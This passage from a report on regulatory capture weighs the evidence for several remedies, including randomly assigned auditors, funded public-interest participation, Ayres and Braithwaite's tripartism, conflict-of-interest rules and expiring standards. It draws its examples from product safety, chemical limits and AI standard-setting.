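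### Remedies and the evidence for them

Paying randomly assigned auditors from a central fund is the only one of these remedies supported by a randomised trial. It makes auditors more honest but doesn't change who writes the rules.

Expertise inside government has helped when officials used it. CPSC staff, for example, caught the flaw in the bassinet committee's limit for folding mattresses. But the same agency gave up its 5-degree limit for inclined sleepers, and British officials did nothing about their own alarming test of cladding. Expertise lets an agency spot a weak standard, but someone still has to be willing to reject it. Wei and colleagues treat building this expertise as urgent. One of the grantmakers they interviewed said that technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening.

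Some indirect evidence supports paying public-interest groups to take part. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that civil society groups bring plenty of evidence when they take part, but that evidence may not change the rules. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Earlier research they review found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. The EU pays consumer and union representatives to work on AI standards, but they have no vote.

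Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed going further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their proposal, called tripartism, a public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to take a company to court. If skipping a safety test saves a company $10 million, and a favour worth $2 million persuades the regulator to overlook it, the company gains $8 million. But if a third party with the same files would catch half of such deals and win a $30 million penalty each time, the company would pay an average of $15 million in penalties, more than it gained.

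The group could be captured as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. The closest example among the cases is the union's joint proposal on beryllium, but by then the science had moved a long way and the producer had stopped defending the old limit. In AI, full access would also mean sharing details of dangerous capabilities with more people. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues for representing the public and cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, but the poll doesn't show that a public seat would produce better rules.

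Conflict-of-interest rules could have kept Dow's toxicologist away from Dow's products, but ACGIH keeps its disclosures confidential, so there is no public evidence of how well its own rules work. Strict bans are also difficult where nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge works or has worked for a developer. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to review officials' conflicts properly, and better training for those offices would be cheap.

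Expiry dates would deal with rules that outlive their evidence, such as the 1971 chemical limits, but what happens when a rule expires matters more than the date. If a limit simply lapses, companies that oppose any limit gain by delaying its replacement. If a stricter limit takes over automatically, such as the level recommended by the government's own scientists, the same companies have a reason to help finish the new rule on time. Nobody tried a stricter default with the chemical limits. It could be unworkable for some substances, so it would need an exception for companies that can show they cannot meet it.
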